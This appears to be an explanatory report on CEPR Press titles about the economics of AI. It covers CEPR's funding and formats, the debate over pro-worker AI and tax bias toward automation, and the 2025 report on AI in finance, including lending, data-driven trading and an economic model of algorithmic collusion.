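# CEPR Press eBooks and Policy Insights on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence

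## CEPR Press and its publications on AI and digital technology

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) is a European network of economists with offices in Paris and London. The economist Richard Portes founded it in 1983 to bring academic research to economic policymakers, and it now has almost 2,000 affiliated researchers at more than 330 institutions in 30 countries. Its imprint, CEPR Press, publishes free eBooks, reports and short policy essays. CEPR also runs VoxEU, a website of brief articles on economic policy, and publishes a long series of working papers.

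CEPR Press has published only one full report on AI, about finance, and a policy essay on AI and work. Most of its other recent titles on digital technology concern money and payments. CEPR's economists publish most of their writing on AI and productivity in working papers and VoxEU articles rather than books. These formats differ a good deal in length and in how much checking a text gets before publication, so it matters which one an argument comes from.

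### Organisation and funding

CEPR had only 25 employees in the year to September 2022, according to its Charity Commission register entry, *The Centre for Economic Policy Research*. Its researchers keep their jobs at universities, central banks and international organisations. According to CEPR's 2025 *Membership Brochure*, their research falls under 14 programme areas, such as labour economics and industrial organisation, and 13 "research and policy networks" on narrower topics, including AI. CEPR moved its headquarters from London to Paris in October 2024 and is now both a British charity and a French association.

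CEPR had income of £8.2 million and spent £8.7 million in the year to September 2024, according to Charici, a website that lists charities' accounts. The register gives a breakdown for 2022, when income was £6.6 million. Government grants and contracts supplied £4.45 million, about two-thirds of that total. Members also contribute, paying €15,000 for a standard membership, €25,000 for a premium one and €50,000 for a partnership. The partners in 2025 were BNP Paribas, Société Générale and the European Central Bank. The lower tiers include most of the euro area's central banks, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), two departments of the European Commission, and several commercial banks and hedge funds. No AI developer or large technology company is on the list.

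Some of these fees include space on VoxEU. Premium members may publish up to five columns a year, standard members can have the same for an extra €5,000, and partners get at least ten. CEPR also offers sponsorship of its reports and their launches. This is not evidence that a sponsor shaped any title on AI, but someone reading a column by a bank's economists should know that the bank may have paid for the opportunity. Under the rules on CEPR's *Governance* page, CEPR takes no institutional positions and its trustees do not review publications beforehand. This protects authors from pressure by the board. It also means that a CEPR Press title has only the authority of its authors and editors, so writing "CEPR argues" is nearly always a mistake.

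The initials cause a second kind of mistake, because a separate body, the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, also goes by CEPR and publishes books. EconPapers' *CEPR Books*, a catalogue page for the Washington centre, lists two by the American economist Dean Baker. Even Brookings has confused the two bodies. Its staff profile *Anton Korinek*, on the economist who leads the European CEPR's work on AI, gives the Washington centre's name instead. Any citation count based on the initials alone will also mix the two.

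### From discussion paper to eBook

CEPR research usually first appears as a discussion paper, a full academic paper with models or data, written for other economists. CEPR's fellows and affiliates circulate more than 1,000 of these a year before journal peer review, which some may never go through. CEPR sells access to the papers to universities and libraries.

A VoxEU column is a short, free version of a discussion paper, written for the public. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), for example, published both a discussion paper and a column titled *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In the paper, they argue that automation raises productivity but cuts workers' share of income. Because workers spend more of what they earn than owners of capital do, progress in AI can depress total demand and cause a slump. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, within limits. In the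 short run AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment, and in the medium run weak demand pushes interest rates towards zero, leaving the bank little room to cut. Fornaro and Wolf therefore add employment subsidies and cuts in labour taxes. The column presents the same argument for readers who want the policy conclusion without the model.

Policy Insights are numbered essays that go deeper than a column but are less extensive than a report. CEPR aims them at economists in governments, international organisations, companies and the media. In most eBooks, one or more editors commission short chapters from many authors and write an introduction that connects them. CEPR Press publishes more than a dozen eBooks and reports a year and has a backlist of over 450 titles. One eBook series, Rapid Response Economics, aims to publish research on urgent policy issues as fast as possible,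 which leaves little time for checking.

The reports come in annual series named after Geneva, Paris and Barcelona. In the Barcelona series, originally called The Future of Banking, a small team writes the whole text, and the published volume may include comments by outside discussants. The 2025 report on AI in finance has five. These comments are the closest thing to open review among the listed publications. The brochure has no mention of refereeing for eBooks, Policy Insights or columns, so readers have to rely on the authors' reputations and any published research they cite.

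CEPR also has a stake in the journal *Economic Policy*, together with the research network CESifo and the university Sciences Po. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prepared a well-known sceptical estimate of AI's economic effects for this journal, not for CEPR Press. The journal's *Simple Macroeconomics of AI* reports a modest effect on GDP and no evidence that AI will reduce inequality in labour income.

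### The AI research and policy network

CEPR set up its research and policy networks because researchers tend to move on once they have finished a single publication. According to CEPR's *Research Policy Networks (RPN)*, each network brings together 15 to 30 experts for a fixed term and may open a debate on VoxEU or produce eBooks and Policy Insights. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has led the AI network since 2024. Korinek's curriculum vitae (Korinek, 2025) also lists a seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The seat is relevant to Korinek's writing on how governments should treat AI companies.

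Korinek expects far more from AI than Acemoglu does. Korinek's CEPR discussion paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, considers a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In that world, labour matters much less to production, productivity rises faster than ever before, and the value of education is in doubt. The paper sets out eight challenges for economists and policymakers.

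Korinek made a similar argument at a 2025 workshop that CEPR organised with the Austrian central bank and the Complexity Science Hub (CSH), a research institute in Vienna. CSH's *The AI Revolution Is Happening* reports that Korinek said European governments should enable AI, use it, and govern it so that it serves society's goals. The experts there advised Europe to put more effort into deploying AI than into training large models from scratch. Daniel Susskind, who has written several books on technology and work, said AI could cause unemployment in two ways. People out of work may lack the skills for the available jobs, live elsewhere or not want them. Alternatively, there may be too few jobs.

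So far the network's visible output has been papers and meetings. RePEc's *Contact information of Centre for Economic Policy Research*, which catalogues CEPR Press books chapter by chapter, lists no volume edited by Korinek for 2025 or the first half of 2026.

### The titles and how much of each concerns AI

Two publications are entirely about AI: Policy Insight 123 (the 2023 essay on "pro-worker" AI) and the 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. A third, *The Future of Work* (2025), is partly about AI. It collects four lectures from a forum that CEPR held with the Paris School of Economics in June 2025. The forum's first day covered AI and the movement of workers between jobs, but only one of the lectures, by David Autor of MIT, has AI in its title.

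CEPR also covers AI in a general eBook, *The Economic Consequences of the Second Trump Administration*. The book first appeared in June 2025, and CEPR later advertised an expanded edition with 44 analyses of subjects from tariffs to Greenland. One of these, "Artificial intelligence development and policy landscape", is by Gary Gensler of MIT, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and one of the book's four editors. Gensler later discussed the administration's AI action plan, its export controls and the international deals over AI hardware in *Trump, trade, and AI growth*, an episode of CEPR's podcast VoxTalks Economics recorded at CEPR's Paris symposium. The book also has a chapter by Moritz Schularick and three co-authors on advanced technology as a strategic need for Europe, though the chapter's title does not mention AI.

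The largest recent collection on digital technology is Niepelt (2025), *Frontiers of Digital Finance*, with 21 chapters on how money and payments are changing. It opens with regional cases. India's instant payment system, launched in 2016, lets any two people or firms pay each other regardless of which bank or app they use. By 2024, nearly 60% of subsidy payments went straight into recipients' accounts. For the euro area, Katrin Assenmacher and Oscar Soons ask how many digital euros each person should be allowed to hold. They find that banks would probably lose deposits on a large scale only if the limit exceeded €5,000.

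The middle of the book is about stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The contributors disagree about them. Harald Uhlig calls the American version "fragile by design", because US law denies issuers accounts at the central bank. Rhys Bidder worries about large departures from the promised price in a crisis, but not about small ones. Near the end, Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Payne describe a three-way conflict in lending through digital platforms, where no arrangement can enforce repayment strongly, keep the platform from overcharging and protect users' privacy all at once. AI hardly features in these discussions. It appears in no chapter title and only twice in Niepelt's long introduction, once where Brazil's central bankers imagine AI helping people to choose financial services, and once where Claudio Tebaldi proposes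 automated advisers for small investors who know little about finance.

In *Digital Money* (2026), the eighth Barcelona report, Niepelt, Cecchetti and colleagues argue that dollar stablecoins now carry dollar claims well beyond the reach of US banking regulation. They see the main questions as who issues money, who anchors its value and who bears the cost when something goes wrong. Their summary of the argument does not mention AI.

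*Can Blockchain Decentralise Money, Contracts, and Finance?* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2026) covers blockchains, the shared ledgers on which most such tokens run. The report, published jointly with a Turin research centre on long-term investment, first explains the technology of ledgers and automatic contracts, then discusses their uses in money, organisations and finance. Its subject is not AI, which appears in none of its four chapter titles.

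The oldest title in the table is a 2022 report in the Future of Banking series by Darrell Duffie, Thierry Foucault, Laura Veldkamp and Xavier Vives. EconPapers' *CEPR Press Book Chapters* lists its introduction, "Finance and Technology", and, on another page, a chapter on technology, data and trading in securities markets. The report is best read as the forerunner of *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, because Foucault and Vives worked on both. It covers data and trading technology in general, and AI appears in neither chapter title.

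| Date | Title | Editors or authors | Format | Main theme | Part about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Technology and Finance* | Duffie, Foucault, Veldkamp, Vives | Report (Future of Banking 4) | Data, payments and trading | Not a main theme |
| Oct 2023 | *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* | Acemoglu, Autor, Johnson | Policy Insight 123 | AI and work | All |
| 2025 | *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* | Foucault, Gambacorta, Jiang, Vives | Report (Barcelona 7) | AI in finance | All |
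| June 2025, later expanded | *The Economic Consequences of the Second Trump Administration* | Gensler, Johnson, Panizza, Weder di Mauro | eBook | US economic policy | 1 chapter of 44 |
| Nov 2025 | *Frontiers of Digital Finance* | Niepelt | eBook | Digital money and payments | Passing mentions |
| Dec 2025 | *The Future of Work* | Petrongolo, Autor, Davis, Bertrand | Collected lectures | Jobs and working conditions | 1 lecture of 4 |
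| Mar 2026 | *Can Blockchain Decentralise Money, Contracts, and Finance?* | Amoussou-Guenou, Biais, Tucci-Piergiovanni | Report (LTI 5) | Blockchains | None in chapter titles |
| June 2026 | *Digital Money* | Cecchetti, Niepelt, Rey, Vives | Report (Barcelona 8) | Stablecoins and the monetary system | None in the summary |

No volume in this list is devoted to productivity, even though it is the question economists ask most often about AI. CEPR has covered it in other formats. In the discussion paper *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that industries which adopted more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar margin in Europe and the United States, with no clear change in employment. They do not claim that AI caused the difference; industries that were already growing fast may also be the ones that adopt new tools. In the VoxEU column *From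 AI investment to GDP growth*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) compare Acemoglu's modest forecast with models in which AI speeds up the creation of knowledge and raises long-run growth. They say it is too early for a definitive estimate.

CEPR Press has no AI volume on competition or regulation either. CEPR has a competition policy network under Tommaso Valletti, but RePEc lists no book on competition among digital firms or on European AI law from January 2025 to mid-2026. Regulation is discussed mainly in the finance report and in Gensler's chapter on American policy. The catalogue covers only books, so it would not include a Policy Insight on either subject.

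### Who writes them

Fourteen people wrote the parts of these titles that are expressly about AI. Three wrote Policy Insight 123, ten contributed to the finance report (five of them as discussants), and the other is Gensler. The catalogues don't list employers, so the following count uses each person's main post and could be off by one. Ten work at universities, two at the central banks of Spain and Portugal, one at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and one at the American bank Citi. Excluding the Citi contributor, seven work in the United States and six in Europe.

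All six Europeans wrote about finance. Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson, all at MIT, wrote the essay on work, and Autor also gave the 2025 lecture on AI. This European publisher has therefore mostly brought American research on AI and jobs to European readers, and the examples and evidence may fit American labour markets better than European ones.

*Frontiers of Digital Finance* drew on a different group, with roughly 27 of its 46 contributors working at central banks or international bodies. Fourteen of those 27 co-wrote a single IMF chapter on sub-Saharan Africa. Excluding that chapter, about 20 of the remaining 32 contributors work in Europe. The officials among them write about systems they run or plan to run, such as the digital euro, so they have inside knowledge but also a stake in the outcome.

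## AI and work: Policy Insight 123 and the 2025 Future of Work lectures

In Policy Insight 123, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) argue that generative AI could either replace workers or help them do more expert work. They think American companies are mostly choosing replacement and that government policy could change this. They propose five policies for the US federal government, which a companion VoxEU column, *How AI can become pro-worker*, extends to Europe. Autor's 2025 lecture for CEPR and the Paris School of Economics is about when a technology makes a worker's skill more valuable and when it makes that skill worthless.

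### Tasks and wages

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also sees patients, consults other doctors, manages staff and keeps up with research. Automating one of these tasks changes the job but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

Automation lowers the pay of people who specialised in the tasks that machines take over. Many of them then compete for lower-paid work, which pushes down wages there too. For this reason Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson reject the idea that AI would reduce inequality by replacing well-paid accountants and financial analysts. But if automation raises productivity enough to make products much cheaper, customers have more to spend on other things, and the firms that make those things hire. Some automation saves very little, however.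 An airline's automated phone menu may cut costs but worsen service, so it displaces staff without creating much demand for labour elsewhere.

New tasks raise wages because they increase the demand for workers. Between about 1870 and 1970, machines pushed much of the American workforce off the farms, while factories, offices and services created better-paid work. Acemoglu and his co-authors say this balance broke down after about 1970 (about 1980 in the VoxEU column). Automation continued at the same pace or faster, but fewer new tasks appeared for people without a university degree, many of whom ended up in cleaning, security or food service.

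The authors think generative AI could restore the balance because it can supply knowledge that a worker lacks. An electrician could diagnose a rare fault, and a nurse could treat routine illnesses that now need a doctor. They cite three studies as proof of concept:

- Programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a set task about 56% faster than programmers without it.
- Professionals with access to ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and the weakest writers improved most.
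- Customer service agents with an AI assistant became about 14% more productive, and new agents reached in three months a standard that had previously taken ten.

These results are good evidence that AI can help people, especially beginners, do their work. They are weaker evidence that it helps them in the labour market, because they measure speed and quality, not pay or the number of jobs. A company whose agents each handle 14% more queries may employ fewer of them. Autor and Thompson also warn that partnerships between people and AI may not last. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were briefly better than either alone, until computers improved enough to play as well without the human. They think the same may now be happening in customer service.

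### Why firms choose automation, and the five policies

Acemoglu and his co-authors give several reasons why companies replace workers even when this does little for productivity. A manager can easily justify automation because it appears to cut costs, whereas training people is expensive and its results are uncertain. Machines don't complain about conditions or join unions. Many AI researchers and technology executives also aim to match and then surpass human abilities, which favours products that replace workers over products that help them.

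They also argue that companies are using AI for intrusive surveillance of their staff, which gives workers less say over their jobs. They give no figures on how common this surveillance is, so it is the least supported part of their account.

Their first proposal is to tax labour and machines equally. The second is to give workers more influence over how AI develops, and to update health and safety rules to limit surveillance and stop employers using poorly tested AI to hire, dismiss or monitor people. The third is for the government to fund research on AI that complements workers, much as the US defence research agency DARPA used competitions to speed up work on self-driving cars. The fourth is to create a central group of AI experts to advise regulators and other agencies, which the VoxEU column suggests Europe could do at EU level. The fifth is for these experts to advise on which AI tools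 are good enough for publicly funded schools and healthcare.

### The tax argument

Suppose a firm can get a job done by a worker for 100 or by software for 115. Without taxes, it would hire the worker. With a 25% tax on labour and a 5% tax on software, the worker costs 125 and the software 120.75. The firm saves 4.25 by automating, although the software uses resources worth 15 more.

The Policy Insight takes its tax rates from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), who put the effective tax on American labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. They estimate that the tax on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall came from more generous rules for deducting the cost of equipment from taxable profit. The table applies these rates to the same example and keeps the labour tax fixed.

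| Tax on software | Cost of the software | Cost of the worker | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (2000) | 138.00 | 125.50 to 133.50 | Worker |
| 10% (2010s) | 126.50 | 125.50 to 133.50 | Depends on the labour tax |
| 5% (after 2017) | 120.75 | 125.50 to 133.50 | Software |

So a change in tax alone can reverse the firm's decision. If the two rates were equal, at any level, the firm would hire the worker. The example taxes capital on its purchase price, but in the model used by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, the tax falls on what an investment earns after depreciation. The example therefore shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

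Their model goes further than the Policy Insight. The best tax rates in it are about 27% on capital and 18% on labour, because problems in the labour market already keep employment too low. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4% and cut the range of automated tasks by about 4%, but the gain in overall welfare would be equivalent to only 0.4% of consumption. These results depend on assumptions about how strongly saving and work respond to taxes.

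The same paper considers a tax on automation for cases where a government can't reform its other taxes. A firm gains almost nothing from automating a task that a person could do at nearly the same cost, but the person still loses the work. With other taxes unchanged, an automation tax of about 10% would raise employment by 1.1% in the model.

Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects to this reasoning with the example of supermarket self-checkouts. It says that counting only the lost till work omits the useful things staff can do instead. Staff can do them only if shops keep them on. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, adds that very high taxes on AI would send its development abroad. That is a reason to cut the tax on labour instead, which would also narrow the gap. The VoxEU column recommends equal treatment in all countries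 but covers only the American case, so it does not show how large the bias is in Europe.

### The 2025 lectures

In *Opening Lecture*, from *The Future of Work*, the Oxford economist Barbara Petrongolo (2025) takes AI as the first of three themes. The second is the growth of home working, which now accounts for 25% to 30% of working time. In CEPR's summary, Petrongolo says that people are adopting AI at an unprecedented pace and that its effects depend on human and institutional choices. This is close to the view in the Policy Insight, but Petrongolo is more cautious about who will gain, calling current knowledge of this largely speculative.

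Petrongolo also presents figures that complicate the Policy Insight's history. The pay gap between American university graduates and people who stopped at high school grew in the 1980s but has been roughly stable for more than 20 years. If automation continued at the same pace and was a main cause of inequality, one might expect the gap to have kept growing. Petrongolo calls these measures rough, and a gap between two groups does not measure inequality within each.

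The second chapter is *Expertise, Artificial Intelligence, and the Work of the Future* (Autor, 2025). Six months before the forum, Autor gave a lecture with almost the same title, *Expertise, AI, and the Work of the Future* (Autor, 2024), at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In it, he compared air traffic controllers with school crossing guards. Both prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn less than a quarter as much because almost any adult could do their job, while controllers need years of training. Expertise is well paid only if few people have it and it is useful for something people will pay for.

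AI can therefore help or harm experts. Radar lets air traffic controllers do more with their training, which makes it more valuable. Navigation apps made the training of London's taxi drivers less valuable. Drivers used to spend about three years memorising the streets, but now anyone with a phone can find their way. Passengers benefit from cheaper taxis, while the drivers lose the advantage they trained for.

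Experts also need to learn how to use a good tool before it improves their work. Autor describes an experiment with CheXpert, a program that reads chest X-rays and did as well as about 64% of radiologists. Radiologists who used it did worse than those who worked alone. They tended to defer to the program when both had low confidence, which is when human judgement was better, and to overrule it when both had high confidence but disagreed. Autor blames the design, since the doctors had no chance to practise and learn when to trust the program.

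The research behind this argument is *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which covers 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018, and rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. Computers took over many tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but with opposite effects on pay and employment. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple bookkeeping and kept the harder problems. Their average pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation, while employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled work, such as calculating prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while employment rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

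Across all the occupations, removing easy tasks was associated with higher pay and fewer jobs, and removing expert tasks with lower pay and more jobs. Autor and Thompson attribute this to how many people are qualified for the remaining work. They acknowledge that productivity rising faster than demand for the clerks' work could also explain the fall in accounting jobs. The data also come from an era when computers followed explicit rules. AI can learn from examples, so applying the pattern to AI is a prediction.

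Their 2026 essay applies that prediction to two professions. AI takes over senior software engineers' routine coding and leaves them the design work, so their pay should rise. Routine coding was the expert part of junior engineers' jobs, so entry-level pay should fall, though more people may be able to enter the field. In healthcare, AI that helps nurses diagnose patients could raise nurses' pay and lower doctors' pay.

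This is more complicated than the view in the Policy Insight, where Autor and his two co-authors said that displacing workers is never good for the labour market. Autor and Thompson now say that opening up an occupation is neither good nor bad in itself. If a tool lets a nurse take on a doctor's tasks, the nurse and patients gain but the doctor may lose, so it is hard to call the tool "pro-worker" without saying which workers it helps.

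### Can governments tell which AI is pro-worker?

In *WTF is Pro-Worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that pro-worker AI has two conflicting aims, to give workers new abilities and to make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to everyone makes it less valuable. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) reports Gans's critique and adds that officials in Washington can't plan a technology's effects on jobs in advance, because those effects come from millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs.

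Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had partly conceded this in 2023. They said that complementary AI is hard to target "in the abstract" but feasible to target in particular sectors, and named education, healthcare and the training of skilled tradespeople. Governments already pay for much of the first two and can see where staff need help. They kept this approach in a longer list of nine policies (Brookings, 2026), which again starts with healthcare and education. At an event reported by The Hamilton Project, a Brookings programme, Johnson also rejected the view that nobody can or should change the direction of technology. He called the current path regrettable and avoidable, and proposed grants for pro-worker AI and fewer licensing barriers, among other measures.

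Choosing a sector makes the problem smaller but doesn't solve it. Policy Insight 123 itself raises the concern that schools short of money will use AI tutors to cut teachers instead of giving pupils more individual help. The software could be identical in both cases. An official can test whether it teaches fractions well, but not how every school will use it. Certification is therefore a weak way to protect jobs unless the government also sets conditions on how schools and hospitals use what they buy.

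Gans's objection applies much less to the tax and surveillance proposals. A government can tax labour and software equally without knowing which programs help workers, and it can restrict an employer's monitoring of staff without predicting the future of an occupation. Of the five policies, research funding and certification depend most on picking the right technology.

### Aghion's case that automation creates jobs

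The French economist Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, disputes the idea that automation is bad for employment. In *Job maker or job taker?*, he describes research that compared similar French firms and found that those that automated created more jobs. Automation made them more productive, so they could sell better or cheaper products, win more customers and hire more people. He reports that early results from Denmark show the same pattern for firms that adopt AI. He therefore opposes taxes on robots, which he says punish firms for becoming more productive.

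This is evidence that a firm which automates need not shrink. It is weaker evidence about jobs in the whole economy, because a firm that automates may take customers from rivals, which then lay people off. Comparing the two firms would make automation look good for jobs even if the total had not changed. Aghion also accepts that the effect varies by occupation and that AI may not create more work for administrative assistants or legal secretaries.

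Part of the disagreement is about the size of the productivity gains. Acemoglu and his co-authors accept that very productive automation can benefit workers by raising demand elsewhere, but they expect uneven gains that go mostly to owners of capital. By Aghion's account, Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly 0.05% a year to productivity. Aghion and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France estimate 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, by analogy with earlier waves of computing and electricity. If they are right, there will be far more new demand to re-employ displaced workers. But AI may not follow the same course, and Aghion says it is too early to know the size of the effect.

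Their policies are partly compatible. Aghion's objection applies to the automation tax that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo consider and to raising taxes on software, but not to cutting taxes on labour, which would make hiring cheaper without penalising firms that automate. Aghion also wants strong support for people who lose their jobs and favours the Danish system, in which the state retrains them and helps them find new work.

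### European evidence from 2026

In their discussion paper on AI adoption, Bick and colleagues test part of this dispute at the level of whole industries, where one firm's gain and a rival's loss both count towards the total. They use surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026 to compare AI use in the United States and Europe, and find large gaps between the two and among European countries. Differences in workforce and type of firm explain an important part of these gaps. AI use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use it. Many workers report meaningful time savings.

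The link between AI use and faster productivity growth, mentioned earlier, is statistically significant. The lack of a clear link with employment is some evidence against large job losses so far in the industries that use AI most. It doesn't confirm Aghion's view that AI creates jobs, because if that were true, one might expect employment in those industries to have grown. Firms that adopt AI may be hiring more while their competitors shrink, in which case Aghion's results for firms and the flat industry totals would both be correct.

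The lack of a clear link also does not prove that AI has no effect. Steady employment in an industry could hide fewer jobs for junior staff and more for senior staff, or a fall in pay like the one inventory clerks experienced. An industry's rate of AI use does not show whether the tools replaced workers' tasks or gave them new ones, which is the Policy Insight's central distinction. To test for these effects, researchers would need to follow the same workers from before their employers adopted AI and record their tasks, pay and employment.

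## AI in finance: the seventh Future of Banking report

In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025) argue that AI makes financial information much cheaper to produce, but that customers may not benefit. Banks and traders could keep the savings as profit, spend them on competing with each other, or hand decisions to programs whose behaviour nobody can explain. The report surveys other research, so its claims depend on the quality of those studies. The evidence on lending comes from records of real loans, while the evidence on collusion between trading programs comes almost entirely from simulations.

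### How the report was produced

Xavier Vives, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, assembled the team. Leonardo Gambacorta of the Bank for International Settlements presented the chapter on banks and regulation, Thierry Foucault of HEC Paris presented the one on securities markets, and Wei Jiang of Emory University presented the one on corporate finance. IESE held a research workshop on 20 March 2025 and a conference on the chapters the next day.

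The programme on IESE Business School's *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* page lists two discussants for each chapter. Diana Bonfim of the Bank of Portugal and Ronit Ghose of Citi discussed Gambacorta's chapter, William Cong and Robin Lumsdaine discussed Foucault's, and Sean Cao and Luca Enriques discussed Jiang's. Ghose's employer, Citi, also supports the IESE initiative behind the series. Gambacorta and Foucault are not neutral judges of all the research either, since Gambacorta co-wrote much of the evidence on Chinese lending and Foucault co-wrote one of the main trading experiments.

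### Escrivá's opening chapter

The first chapter is an edited speech by José Luis Escrivá, governor of the Bank of Spain. He argues that AI could raise productivity in services, which earlier technologies changed less than they changed manufacturing, and that finance should be among the first sectors to gain. But if a few companies supply most of the AI, the failure of one could spread through the financial system. Banks could also lose money by investing early in a technology that turns out to be inferior, or lose customers by investing late.

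Escrivá names seven things that central banks need in order to use AI widely: computing power, models, cloud services, data, skilled staff, clear regulation and cooperation. Spanish businesses told the Bank of Spain in a survey that a lack of skilled staff was their main obstacle.

Escrivá's most debatable claim is that regulation can speed up adoption. He says that companies unsure of the law may never move from trials to everyday use, and that the EU's AI Act could remove that uncertainty. The Act treats systems that assess individuals for credit as high-risk. However, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The delay gives lenders more time to prepare but postpones the clarity he expected.

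### Lending, central banking and supervision

A bank often can't tell how risky a small firm is, so it asks for collateral, usually property that it can seize if the firm doesn't repay. A technology company that runs a payment app can see the firm's sales every day. It can lend based on that record, deduct repayments from the firm's revenue, and threaten to exclude the firm from the platform if it defaults. Machine learning helps because it can find combinations of warning signs that a simple scoring formula misses.

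The best evidence that data can replace collateral is a study by Gambacorta and co-authors of more than 2 million Chinese firms. The firms were chosen at random from those with credit from banks and from Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. Where house prices were 10% higher, secured bank lending was about 5.4% higher and unsecured bank lending about 2%. Ant's lending followed each firm's sales instead, and was only 0.6% higher where house prices were 10% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

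Lending without collateral could weaken monetary policy, because lower interest rates normally help firms borrow more by raising the value of the property they use as collateral. But it could also let sound firms keep borrowing during a property slump. The result may not carry over to Europe. Ant's threat of exclusion works best where firms have few alternatives, as in China, where two companies dominate mobile payments. This market power makes the lending safe for Ant, but it is also one of the main concerns the report raises.

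Foucault and colleagues also compare Chinese banks with MYbank, Ant's online bank, on loans to small and medium-sized firms.

| Year | Bad loans, banks | Bad loans, MYbank | Interest rate, banks | Interest rate, MYbank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.50% | 1.30% | 6.16% | 13.39% |
| 2020 | 2.99% | 1.52% | 5.88% | 9.03% |
| 2022 | 2.18% | 1.94% | 5.25% | 7.74% |

They use these figures to show that technology companies' loans default less often. This was clearly true in 2018, but by 2022 the gap had almost closed (the banks' bad-loan figure for that year runs only to April). MYbank still charged about 2.5 percentage points more. The authors suggest this is because MYbank pays more for its funding, serves smaller and riskier firms, and has high fixed computing costs.

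AI could also help a lender work out the highest rate each borrower would pay. Suppose a loan costs the lender 5%, and three borrowers would pay up to 6%, 9% and 12%. Competition would push the rate down to 5%. A monopolist that had to charge a single rate would choose 9% and lose the first borrower. With enough data, the monopolist could instead charge each borrower their maximum. All three would get a loan, but none would be better off for having it, so wider access to credit does not prove that borrowers gain.

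Central banks use similar methods to watch payments and supervise banks. The central banks of Canada and the Netherlands have tested autoencoders, programs that learn to compress and then rebuild a normal day's payments. When a program rebuilds a day badly, something unusual has happened, such as a bank run. The European Central Bank's Athena sorts supervisory documents, and a Brazilian system finds borrowers for whom banks have set aside too little money. The report warns that supervisors and banks using similar models could share blind spots. It gives no measure of how often these tools miss a problem, so it is hard to know how serious this risk is.

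### Abundant data and automated trading

Investors used to rely mainly on company accounts. Now they can also buy data such as satellite photographs of shop car parks and card payment records, and use machine learning to make forecasts from it. In a study cited in the report, Cao and co-authors compared 922,157 forecasts of share returns from 2001 to 2018. The machine beat human analysts 54.5% of the time. A version that also used the analysts' forecasts beat the machine alone 54.8% of the time, so the analysts had information that the machine lacked.

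Improving some forecasts helps society more than improving others. New data such as card payments can help analysts predict next quarter's sales but are little help in predicting whether a new aircraft engine will succeed in ten years. Dessaint and co-authors studied American analysts' profit forecasts from 1980 to 2017 and found that short-term forecasts became more accurate while those more than two years ahead became less so. Both changes were larger where analysts made more use of the new data. Analysts have limited time, and cheap data probably lead them to spend more of it on short-term forecasts. If share prices also come to reflect companies' long-term prospects less accurately, companies whose investments take many years to pay off could find it harder to raise money.

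Cheaper information may also not make financial services much cheaper. The cost of financial intermediation in the United States stayed at about 2% of the assets involved from 1886 to 2012, despite the telephone and the computer. One explanation is that better-informed traders profit at the expense of others. If technology cuts the true cost from 2 cents per dollar to 1.5 cents, but losses to better-informed traders add 0.3 cents, customers save only 0.2 cents. Trading firms have a reason to keep buying faster computers because they ignore the losses they cause others and fear falling behind their rivals.

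### How trading programs can collude

Market makers are firms that offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The difference, called the spread, is their income and a cost to other investors. Competing firms can win business by narrowing their spreads. If they agreed to keep spreads wide, they would be running an illegal cartel. In algorithmic collusion, the firms' algorithms keep spreads wide without such an agreement.

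Suppose two programs each earn 5 per period while both keep their spreads wide. A program that undercuts its rival earns 8 in that period but only 2 in every later period, because the rival responds. Let *d* be the value today of earning 1 next period. Keeping the spread wide for ever is worth 5/(1 − *d*), and undercutting is worth 8 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Wide spreads can last if keeping them is worth at least as much as undercutting, which is true when *d* is at least one half.

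| Value of next period (*d*) | Keep spread wide | Undercut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.33 | 9.33 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 12.50 | 11 |

Trading programs can interact many times a second, so profit in the next period is worth almost as much as profit now. Discounting of future profit is therefore unlikely to end collusion between them. Collusion could still break down if a new competitor enters or if a program cannot distinguish a rival's undercutting from a market movement.

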